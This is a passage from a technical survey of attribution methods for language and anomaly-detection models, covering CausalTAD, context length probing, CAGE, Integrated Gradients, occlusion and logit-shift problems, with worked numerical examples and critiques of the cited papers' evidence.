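Some systems have no causal order because their variables affect each other, as prices and demand do. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that the possible root causes of an outlier can still be shortlisted if the relationships are linear and the disturbance is strong enough. The shortlist contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes in the same loop.

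*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a causal order. Its method replaces one sensor's readings with readings from normal periods when the other sensors behaved similarly, and measures how far the anomaly score falls. In the weather log, replacing July with the months of other snowy days would lower the surprisal by 3.81 nats on average. Replacing snow with the weather of other July days would lower it by the same amount, so July and snow would still be tied.

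### CausalTAD

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalTAD*, try to find a causal order automatically and use it to improve AnoLLM. In their example, a job advert with a high salary and low requirements for education and skills looks suspicious until one reads that the work is extremely dangerous. If the job description comes before the other columns, the model can take the danger into account when it predicts them.

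CausalTAD first has a language model read sample rows and propose broader factors, such as "compensation", which might combine the salary and benefits columns. Another language model gives every row a value for each factor. A standard causal discovery algorithm then estimates which factors influence which others, and how strongly.

The next step turns this graph into an order of columns. If one factor influences another, each column behind the first factor gets a preference for coming before each column behind the second, with a weight equal to the strength of the influence. The preferences can conflict, because the same column may belong to several factors. Finding the order that satisfies the greatest total weight of preferences is known as the *linear ordering problem*:

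maximise Σ w(a → b), summed over all pairs where column a comes before column b

The problem is very hard to solve with many columns, but a solver can handle the few dozen in a typical table. CausalTAD keeps several orders that reach at least 90% of the best total. It fine-tunes the model on these orders and averages the scores over them, as AnoLLM does with random ones. Finally, it multiplies each column's score by the number of factors the column belongs to.

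Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 17,880 job adverts, of which 866 were fake.

| Version | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Random orders (AnoLLM) | 0.800 |
| Causal orders | 0.844 |
| Causal orders and reweighted columns | 0.873 |

Two other causal discovery algorithms gave 0.842 and 0.843 before reweighting, so the result does not depend on the choice of algorithm. It is less clear that causality explains the improvement. AnoLLM must learn to predict the columns in any order, while CausalTAD learns only a small number of orders, which may be easier. Training on the same number of arbitrary orders would separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test. Tsai and colleagues found that training on the original column order alone made AnoLLM worse, so fewer orders are not always better.

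The results on 30 mostly numerical datasets raise the same doubt. The average rose from 0.788 to 0.835, but 21 of the tables have no column names, so the language model had to propose factors for columns called A, B and C. One of the largest gains, from 0.627 to 0.893, was on one of these tables. Tsai and colleagues had reported an average of 0.884 for AnoLLM on their own 30 datasets, higher than both averages here. If the two collections are the same, AnoLLM may have been at a disadvantage in the new comparison. CausalTAD also scored lower than AnoLLM on three of the datasets, although Wang and colleagues say it consistently outperforms earlier methods.

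Like AnoLLM's own results, these figures all measure detection, not attribution. The reweighting may make the column scores harder to interpret. A column with a score of 3 nats that belongs to three factors ends up with 9, which ranks it above a column with a score of 7 that belongs to one factor. A column that belongs to no factor gets zero, however improbable its value is.

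## Explaining one generated token by the inputs before it

So far the target score has been the surprisal of a whole record. The editor who wants to know why a model wrote "The judges upheld the appeal" instead needs to explain the probability of one word, dividing the credit for it between the news report and the generated prefix.

The chain rule splits the probability of a text into one factor per word. The probability of the word y after everything before it, p(y | x₁, …, xₙ), is one of these factors. The rule doesn't split it further, so it doesn't show how much each earlier word contributed to y.

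The surprisals of the earlier words are no substitute for attributions, because they don't depend on y. Every earlier word would have had the same surprisal if the summary had ended with "conviction". A surprising input also need not be influential. The random job number in the factory log has a surprisal of 13.8 nats but does not affect the prediction of the machine's status.

### Revealing the inputs one at a time

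The nearest equivalent of a conditional score comes from revealing the inputs one by one and recording how much each changes the log-probability of y:

cₖ = ln p(y | x₁, …, xₖ) − ln p(y | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Suppose a bank's model predicts the currency of a payment made in Icelandic krónur. With no other information, the model assigns krónur a probability of 0.001. Adding the merchant type, a car hire firm, to the input doubles this probability, because travellers often hire cars. Adding the country, Iceland, raises it to 0.8.

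| Newest input | Probability of krónur | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | |
| Merchant: car hire | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Country: Iceland | 0.8 | 5.99 |

The contributions are ln 2 and ln 400. They add up to 6.68 nats, which is the final log-probability minus the initial one, so the attribution is complete. Its baseline is the prediction from no inputs.

A contribution can also be negative, as with the €950 payment at a petrol station. About 1% of all payments are between €900 and €1,000, but only 0.05% of those at petrol stations are. The station therefore contributes ln(0.0005 ÷ 0.01), or −3.00 nats, to the log-probability of the amount. Then revealing the country and the time leaves the probability at 0.0005, so together they contribute nothing. The bank's investigator could not get this answer from the table of surprisals, where the petrol station's surprisal was 2.30 nats.

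These contributions come only from the model's own probabilities, but they are not strictly intrinsic. Predicting the currency from the merchant and the country requires only the last probability, 0.8. The other two require extra predictions, which a network trained in one fixed order may have no direct way to make. AnoLLM and other models that can predict a feature from any set of others can make these predictions, but they need more passes to do it.

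### The same contribution from the other side

Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate each contribution. The joint probability of xₖ and y, given the earlier inputs, factorises in two ways:

p(y | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) × p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, y) = p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) × p(y | x₁, …, xₖ)

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

cₖ = ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, y) − ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

An input's contribution is therefore how much lower its surprisal would have been if the model had been given y in advance. If 5% of all payments go to car hire firms, "car hire" has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. If the share is 10% among payments in krónur, the currency lowers that surprisal to 2.30, so "car hire" contributes 0.69. Among car hire payments, Iceland has probability 0.0025 and a surprisal of 5.99. If nobody outside Iceland charges in krónur, the currency makes Iceland certain, so its contribution is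 the full 5.99.

The conditional score of xₖ is only one of the two terms in the identity. The other is the surprisal of xₖ when y is also given. If xₖ is categorical, this second term cannot be negative, so an input can raise the log-probability of y by at most its own conditional score. There is no such limit on how far an input can lower the log-probability.

This difference is the pointwise mutual information of xₖ and y, given the earlier inputs. It resembles a weight of evidence, except that it compares records containing y with all records instead of with those of a rival class.

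*LongLLMLingua* (2023) uses the second form of the calculation to shorten long prompts. It compares each token's surprisal with and without the user's question (y) in front of the text, and gives a high score to tokens that the question makes easier to predict. A token unrelated to the question gets a low score even if its surprisal is high. With a real language model, the two forms may not agree exactly, because the model's probabilities can depend on the order of the text.

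The order of the inputs matters here too. Suppose 80% of payments in Iceland are in krónur, regardless of the type of merchant. If the model is given the country first, Iceland gets all 6.68 nats and car hire gets zero. Car hire got 0.69 in the table only because it made Iceland more likely. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values for this prediction, 6.34 nats for Iceland and 0.35 for car hire.

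### Context length probing

Text adds a complication because y has a fixed position. After "The judges upheld", the probability that the next word is "appeal" is close to zero, since the sentence needs an article first. If an editor revealed the summary word by word from the beginning, "the" would therefore get nearly all the credit for "appeal", although almost any noun could follow it.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, avoid this by starting with the word just before the target and adding earlier words one at a time, so the target is always the next word. The numbers below are invented, and the later rows add several words at once.

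| Context | Probability of "appeal" | Contribution of the added words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0001 | |
| upheld the | 0.10 | 6.91 |
| The judges upheld the | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| News report, then "The judges upheld the" | 0.40 | 1.20 |

These numbers would tell the editor that "upheld" made "appeal" a plausible word and that the news report then more than tripled its probability.

The table uses the log-probability of the target word, but Cífka and Liutkus mainly use the KL divergence, over the whole vocabulary, between the model's prediction with the longest context and its prediction with a shorter one. A word scores highly if adding it brings the prediction much closer to the longest-context prediction. They chose this measure because the actual next word may be only one of many plausible continuations. For text the model generated itself, they suggest that a measure based on the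 generated token may be better, and their online demo includes one. The editor would need that version, because a word can bring the whole prediction closer to the longest-context prediction while making "appeal" less likely.

The method works with any autoregressive language model that accepts text starting at an arbitrary point, and it needs only the output probabilities. One pass over a stretch of text predicts all its tokens, using contexts that all begin at the start of the stretch. Starting a new pass at each token of a document therefore covers every target with every context length up to the maximum, but this still takes 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token document.

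Cífka and Liutkus tested context length probing on two sizes of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using eight English documents totaling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from adding between 8 and 256 tokens of context. Names were an exception. They were the hardest kind of word to predict from a short context, but they kept getting easier as the context grew, and with more than about 160 tokens they were easier than ordinary nouns. In one passage that says someone is afraid of birds, "owl" and "swoop" much earlier in the text caused some of the largest changes in the prediction of "birds".

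These examples are plausible, but nobody had marked the words the model should have relied on, so they don't test whether the scores are right. The leftward order also means that nearby words are credited first for any information they share with distant ones. If a report names the defendant twice, the later mention may get most of the credit for the name in the summary and the earlier one almost none. As Cífka and Liutkus point out, a high score means a word adds something to the context after it, not that it is important in isolation.

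Cutting off the start of a text can also produce an unnatural input. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this is acceptable because developers usually train language models on fixed-length chunks, which often begin in the middle of a document. They acknowledge that a model trained on differently prepared data might need retraining. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, whose later training consists of complete conversations. The shortest contexts would contain part of an answer with no question, and an instruction such as "summarise this report" might appear only in the longest ones.

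### Generated tokens as outputs and inputs

The model wrote the words "The judges upheld the", so they are part of what the editor needs explained, but they are also inputs to the prediction of "appeal". In the invented figures, this generated prefix accounts for 7.09 of the total 8.29 nats (86%).

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question. The paper lists five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE. The right-hand column applies them to an editor who wants to know which part of the news report led to the mistake.

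| Choice | Editor's example |
|---|---|
| Score to explain | Log-probability of "appeal" |
| Conditioning (what stays fixed) | "The judges upheld the" |
| Output to explain | The word "appeal" |
| Process of generation | One token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features | The words of the news report |

A fixed token stays in the model's input with its actual value, but the method does not vary it or give it any credit. Here, the baseline becomes the prediction from "The judges upheld the" alone, so the amount to divide among the words of the report falls from 8.29 nats to 1.20.

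Nguyen illustrates the difference with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which is a reasonable account of how the model predicted the next word. If the French prefix stays fixed and only the prompt tokens can receive credit, it goes mainly to "black". One can also attribute the whole French sentence to the prompt words, using the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities as the score.

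The *self-attribution fallacy* is to read the first kind of attribution as an answer to a question about the prompt. An editor who saw 86% of the credit on the prefix might decide that the news report had little to do with the mistake, even though the report had more than tripled the probability of the wrong word. The repairs also differ, since a problem with the prefix points to the way the model generates text, while a problem with the report points to a particular passage in the source.

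Nguyen measured how much credit the prefix gets in practice using OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients, with all-zero inputs as the baseline, to attribute the logit of each generated token to everything before it.

On average, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution, measured by absolute value. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and much of that went to the start-of-text marker, which carries no content.

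The prefix can take a far larger share of the attribution when the model reasons at length before it answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested this with another model, Qwen3-8B, and another attribution method, on a task that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. With extended reasoning, the reasoning tokens' share rose from about 80% to over 90%. The relevant input tokens also became harder to find. The proportion of them ranked in the top 10% of input tokens fell from 26% to less than 10%, even though the ranking excluded generated tokens.

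Nguyen's next experiment suggests that hiding the prefix's scores is not enough to correct for this. Hiding them leaves the prompt tokens in the same order, but when Nguyen repeated the calculation with the prefix fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared just over half of their top five tokens. The order changes because Integrated Gradients then measures the prompt's effect with the real prefix present throughout, instead of fading both in from zero together.

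### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The choice of score matters even when the output is the same token. Nguyen compared the rankings of the prompt tokens for three scores.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 |

A logit measures support for one token without comparing it to other tokens. If an input raises every token's logit by the same amount, the logit of "appeal" rises but its probability doesn't change.

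Probability and log-probability can rank inputs differently, even though one always rises with the other, because logarithms give more weight to changes that start from a very small probability. For example, if revealing one input raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and then revealing a second raises it to 0.8, the first contributes more to the log-probability (4.61 nats versus 2.08), but the second contributes more to the probability (0.7 versus 0.099).

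Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because it adds up gradients along a path. At any point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so both rank the inputs identically. But the probability changes along the path, so using its gradient gives more weight to the parts where the probability is higher. A method that takes one gradient at the actual input would not have this disagreement.

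These experiments show that the choices can matter, but the exact figures may not carry over to other settings because they come from 120 prompts with short answers, one attribution method and essentially one model. Integrated Gradients also failed to satisfy completeness on this model, for reasons connected with the model's sub-networks, so numerical error may account for some of the reordering. The correlations don't show which ranking is best. Nguyen leaves the choice of question to the user, and the editor could reasonably ask about both the prefix and the report.

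### CAGE

Fixing the prefix can understate the prompt's influence when the model reasons in steps. For example, a prompt might say "Anna has three boxes of four pencils. She gives away five." The model writes "She starts with 12 pencils" and then "The answer is 7". It can calculate the 7 from the 12 without using the boxes again. If the sentence containing the 12 stays fixed, the boxes may therefore receive a low attribution score for the answer, although the model needed them to get the 12.

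Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present a method called CAGE that passes credit back through the generated text. It first applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, with all the earlier sentences as inputs. It then replaces negative scores with zero and scales the remaining scores so that they add up to one for each generated sentence. The result is a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones. (The method also works with single tokens, but sentences are cheaper.)

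The invented weights below show what happens next.

| Sentence to explain | Boxes | Gives away five | Starts with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| The answer is 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Judged by direct influence alone, the sentence about giving away five pencils seems three times as important to the answer as the sentence about the boxes (0.3 versus 0.1). The other 0.6 of the answer's credit goes to the intermediate sentence, which got 0.9 of its credit from the boxes sentence and 0.1 from the pencils sentence. CAGE passes that credit back to the prompt, so the boxes sentence gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the pencils sentence gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. This reverses the ranking, and the scores for the prompt still add up to one.

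With more sentences there are more paths to include. If the matrix A holds the weights of the arrows, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

### CAGE's assumptions

Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. These simplifications affect what the scores mean.

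Removing negative scores hides inputs that made the output less likely. If CAGE used the stepwise contributions from the bank example, the petrol station's −3.00 nats would become zero, even though the station was the main reason for the amount's low probability.

Scaling the scores to add up to one hides how strong they were. Raw scores of 4 and 2 nats become two thirds and one third, and so do scores of 0.02 and 0.01. If the model wrote a sentence almost entirely from what it learned in training, CAGE would still attribute the whole sentence to the prompt. Because of the scaling, the final scores are shares of influence and don't add up to any change in the log-probability of the answer.

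Multiplying weights along a path also assumes that a sentence passes on its influences in fixed proportions. If an intermediate sentence contains a date from one part of the prompt and a price from another, and the answer uses only the price, CAGE still gives some of the credit to the source of the date. Using tokens instead of sentences would reduce this problem but require computing many more attributions.

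Without the first two simplifications, the scores could grow very large or keep changing sign as they passed through the graph. Walker and Ewetz defend these simplifications with an experiment on 100 inputs, in which the full version of CAGE usually did best. The difference was clear when the underlying method measured the effect of replacing sentences. With a method based on attention and gradients, the version without scaling was slightly better on the smaller of the two models, so the evidence for scaling is less consistent than Walker and Ewetz claim.

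### What CAGE improved

The main test deletes sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how quickly the probability of the original output falls. A faster fall suggests that the model relied on the sentences with high scores. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct influences from the prompt and ignoring the generated text.

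CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, with 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. On a third dataset, which contains arithmetic problems, it did better in all 40 comparisons across four models, with an average improvement of 16% and a maximum of 37%.

The gains depended a good deal on the underlying attribution method. For questions that require several facts, one measure of the remaining probability fell from 0.305 to 0.230 when CAGE used the effect of replacing sentences. It fell only from 0.185 to 0.184 in a comparison that used a baseline named after context length probing. That baseline replaced individual sentences instead of extending the context leftwards, so the comparison did not test Cífka and Liutkus's original method.

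The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, an average gain in faithfulness of up to 40%. That figure comes from a different measure on the arithmetic problems, the proportion of necessary sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure. However, each distractor the researchers added to these problems consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence", which a model can probably ignore more easily than a misleading fact. The measure also assumes that every necessary sentence deserves the same credit.

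One of the other two datasets is also an unusual test of generated text. The model is prompted to list some of the facts provided, but the researchers chose the "generated" facts themselves, so the model computed probabilities for sentences it had not written.

### Longer chains and whole responses

CAGE computes an attribution for every generated sentence, which takes a lot of computation when a model reasons over thousands of tokens. FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, groups the generated tokens instead. It first attributes the final answer to everything before it, then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights to combine those tokens into a single target for the next round. In their tests, even one extra round made the attributions more faithful.

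*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a sum over direct and indirect paths to models that process both images and text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a causal model to the steps of one chain of thought, based on how each step affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of passes through the language model grows linearly with the number of steps.

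Conversations with software agents have the same problem on a larger scale. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single attribution points to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. Tracing each important message back to its own sources leads to the customer's earlier statement about a health problem. Across four models, this raised the proportion of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

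This is good evidence that a single attribution often stops too early, although language models produced the reference answers and the researchers reviewed only a sample of them. It is weaker evidence about what the assistant relied on. In one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages, but the attributions came from other models reading the transcript. Such surrogate explanations can locate the information behind a claim without showing that GPT-4.1 used it.

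Another approach is to explain the generated reasoning together with the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the whole response as the target score. It replaces all the chosen context tokens with end-of-text markers, measures how much the score changes, and divides that change among the tokens. Unlike CAGE's scores, these contributions can be negative, and they add up exactly to the measured change. In the pencil example, the boxes would get credit directly for helping to produce "She starts with 12 pencils", rather than through credit passed back from the answer. But most of a long response is reasoning, so an input can get a high score for shaping the reasoning even if the final answer would have been the same without that input.

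## How gradient and perturbation methods explain an autoregressive model

CAGE starts with scores from an ordinary attribution method and uses them to trace credit back through generated text. Most ordinary methods either differentiate the model's output or alter its input. They can also explain why the model gave a whole record a low probability, so their results can be compared directly with conditional scores.

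### Two thermometers that disagree

Suppose a town has two thermometers, and each reading is the number of standard deviations above or below the seasonal average. Both readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One day the first thermometer reads x₁ = 2 and the second reads x₂ = 0. Neither reading is very unusual alone, but the two almost never differ by this much.

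The most probable record is (0, 0). The surprisal above that minimum is

E(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ 0.38

For this record it is 4 ÷ 0.38, or 10.53 nats. Measuring from the minimum also removes the effect of the units.

An autoregressive model that scores x₁ = 2 first gives it 2² ÷ 2, or 2.00. Its prediction for x₂ then has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19, so x₂ = 0 scores 1.8² ÷ 0.38, or 8.53. In the reverse order, x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 10.53. Averaging the two orders gives 6.26 for x₁ and 4.26 for x₂.

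The *gradient* is the rate at which the target score changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. It is (2x₁ − 1.8x₂) ÷ 0.38 for the first thermometer, or 10.53 nats per standard deviation, and (2x₂ − 1.8x₁) ÷ 0.38 for the second, or −9.47. (The first rate equals the record's total only because x₁ happens to be 2.)

*Gradient times input* multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives 21.05 and 0. For a linear function that is zero at the origin, the products would add up to the output. Here the surprisal grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so the products add up to twice the total.

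Integrated Gradients corrects this by using gradients from the whole path between a baseline x′ and the input, not only from its end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i for a function F as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's change from the baseline by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the gradient for x₁ rises from 0 to 10.53 and averages 5.26. Multiplying that average by the change of 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 10.53. The second reading equals its baseline value, so its attribution is zero.

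*Occlusion* replaces one feature at a time and measures how far the target score falls. Replacing x₁ with its mean, 0, lowers the surprisal by the full 10.53 nats. Replacing x₂ with its mean changes nothing, because x₂ is already 0. Occlusion can also replace a feature with its expected value given the other reading. Given x₂ = 0, the expected x₁ is still 0, so the result for x₁ is the same. Given x₁ = 2, the expected x₂ is 1.8, and replacing x₂ with this value lowers the surprisal by 8.53 nats, to 2.00.

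| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 0 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional scores, x₁ first | 2.00 | 8.53 | How improbable was x₁, and then x₂ given x₁? |
| Conditional scores, x₂ first | 10.53 | 0 | How improbable was x₂, and then x₁ given x₂? |
| Average over both orders | 6.26 | 4.26 | How improbable was each reading on average, over all positions in the ordering? |
| Gradient | 10.53 | −9.47 | How would a small change in each reading alter the surprisal? |
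| Integrated Gradients from the mean | 10.53 | 0 | How much did each reading add on a straight path from an average day? |
| Occlusion by the mean | 10.53 | 0 | How much would an average reading lower the surprisal? |
| Occlusion by the conditional mean | 10.53 | 8.53 | How much would the reading predicted by the other thermometer lower it? |

Only the gradient shows that lowering x₁ or raising x₂ would make the record more probable. But its two values are rates of change and don't divide the 10.53 nats between x₁ and x₂.

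Integrated Gradients and occlusion by the mean assign all of the attribution to the first thermometer, because the second already shows the baseline value. Using (0, 0) as the baseline amounts to assuming that the day was average. If the day was actually hot, (2, 1.8) would be a better baseline, and Integrated Gradients would then assign 0 to x₁ and 8.53 to x₂. An intermediate baseline of (1, 1) gives 5.53 and 4.47. The choice of ordering and the choice of baseline therefore have similar effects here, since either can determine in advance which reading receives the attribution.

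Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the reference needs particular care when the output is a real number. A classifier has a natural zero at the boundary between two classes, but a predicted price or temperature does not, and neither does surprisal. In this example, the average day's surprisal is 1 nat above the minimum, so the most probable record isn't a typical one.

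Occlusion that replaces a reading with its conditional mean scores each reading given the other, so it counts the disagreement between them twice, as with July and snow. The scores add up to 19.05.

The target can also be a single prediction, such as the surprisal of x₂ given x₁. Here that surprisal is 8.53 nats above its minimum, and the only input is x₁. Replacing x₁ with its mean lowers the surprisal to its minimum, so occlusion attributes all 8.53 nats to x₁. The conditional scores attribute the same 8.53 nats to x₂. Both attributions are correct because x₁ makes x₂ improbable.

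### Why Integrated Gradients uses a path

A plain gradient can miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along the path from 0 to 2, including the sloping part, so it attributes the full change to x.

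Integrated Gradients can also give different attributions from the Shapley average over feature orders, even with the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley average splits it equally because the output stays at 0 until both features have their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

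In practice, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the attributions within 5% of completeness, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They support the method with axioms and worked examples rather than measured comparisons. They argue that tests that alter the input can't distinguish faults in the attribution from faults in the model or the effects of unnatural data.

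### Replacing features independently or conditionally

A single replacement value is often arbitrary, so many methods average over randomly drawn values. These can be drawn *independently* of the other features or *conditionally* on them. Sarpong and Commey point out that Shapley values based on the two kinds of replacement agree in general only if the features are independent.

In the thermometer example, independent replacement gives x₁ a score of 7.89 nats and x₂ a score of −2.63 nats. The second score is negative because a random second reading would make the record 2.63 nats more surprising on average. Conditional replacement gives 10.03 and 8.03 nats. Each is 0.5 nats lower than the score from occlusion by the conditional mean, because the expected surprisal of each reading is 0.5 nats above its minimum. Conditional replacement therefore includes the entropy correction described earlier,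 with every other feature as context.

Independent replacement can create impossible records, as with the census data earlier, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Conditional replacement avoids this but can credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and both thermometers read 2. With independent replacement, the Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With conditional replacement, they are 1.1 and 0.9, because x₂ alone predicts an output of 1.8.

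*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats the choice of replacement values as a causal problem. Changing one input is an intervention on the model that leaves the other inputs unchanged. On this view, the replacement value should be chosen independently of the other inputs, even if the inputs are correlated in the world.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications that neither independent nor conditional replacement of features is right in general. Independent replacement credits only features the model uses, while conditional replacement respects the correlations in the data (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). Someone checking whether a lending model uses a person's age would want independent replacement, but someone studying which measurements carry information about a disease might prefer conditional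 replacement.

The choice is less clear for a density model, because the correlations are what the model has learned. For example, two thermometers disagree only when their readings depart from their usual relationship. Replacing one reading independently of the other can introduce a new disagreement, and the change in surprisal then reflects both the original disagreement and the new one.

An autoregressive model can generate some conditional replacements itself. A model that generates x₁ before x₂ can sample a new x₂ given x₁ directly, but it needs Bayes' rule or another model to sample x₁ given x₂. A model that can generate the variables in any order can sample either one directly.

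### Gradients and token embeddings

A word can't be changed by a small amount, so there is no gradient with respect to a word like "appeal". A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Gradient methods differentiate with respect to these numbers and usually add up the results for each token. When AnoLLM represents an amount as the text "8.1", for example, one can take gradients with respect to the embeddings of its tokens but not the amount itself.

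Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all zeros because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, though they acknowledge that an all-zero input isn't valid text. In their translation example, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

The points between the baseline and the real text don't correspond to any tokens either. Nguyen cites two later versions of the method, Discretized and Sequential Integrated Gradients, which follow different paths and produce different scores.

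Embedding gradients also leave out part of a record's improbability. In the surprisal of a whole text, each token appears first as a value to predict and then as an input to later predictions. The gradient with respect to its embedding captures only the second role. If the invented card payment ends with the amount, the amount influences no later prediction, so its gradient is zero even though it accounts for 7.60 of the 11.56 nats. The petrol station's gradient reflects its effect in making the amount improbable, but not the station's own 2.30 nats.

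The thermometer example doesn't have this problem, because the density formula includes x₂ directly. For language models, embedding gradients are better suited to explaining one prediction by its inputs than to finding the improbable part of a record.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Gradient methods often explain a token's logit, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that such an explanation can therefore change arbitrarily without changing the probabilities.

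A network converts its logits fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels, but it adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient.

Suppose a model is choosing between "appeal", with a logit of 2, and "conviction", with a logit of 1, so "appeal" has a probability of 0.73. A second model makes the same predictions but adds 5 to both logits whenever the word "judges" is in the text. Explaining the second model's logit for "appeal" would make "judges" look very important, although the extra 5 doesn't change either word's probability. This happens with occlusion as well as gradients.

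*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier, that gave the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as an unnormalised model of the data:

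p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant. With equally common classes, the gradient of a logit is then the gradient of ln p(x | class i), which describes how typical the image is of its class.

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained image classifiers with an extra term that brought this hidden density closer to the real data. The gradients became more structured and explained the predictions better, while moving the density away from the data had the opposite effect. The extra term also reduced accuracy on a set of small photographs with 100 classes from 78.0% to 72.2%.

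A logit gradient may therefore partly reflect how probable the input is, when the user wants to know why the model preferred one output. Using the log-probability removes the effect of g. Subtracting one logit from another also removes it, and the gradient of the difference explains why the model wrote "appeal" instead of "conviction". Neither change makes gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models with similar losses can have very different loss gradients.

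### Jumps in mixture-of-experts models

Integrated Gradients is complete only if the output changes smoothly enough along the path. This condition can fail in OLMoE and other *mixture-of-experts* models, where a router chooses the sub-networks (experts) for each token. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real text, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. Integrated Gradients misses this jump because a gradient measures only the slope on either side of it.

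Suppose a function equals x below 1 and x + 2 from 1 upwards. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 4. The slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 and misses half the change, however many steps it uses to approximate the integral.

Nguyen, who proposed the five-part contract described in the previous section, measured the *completeness residual* on OLMoE for 60 questions. This is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. Nguyen measured it both with the router selecting experts again at every step and with the router frozen to the experts it had selected for the real text.

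| Steps | Median residual, router chooses again | Median residual, router frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

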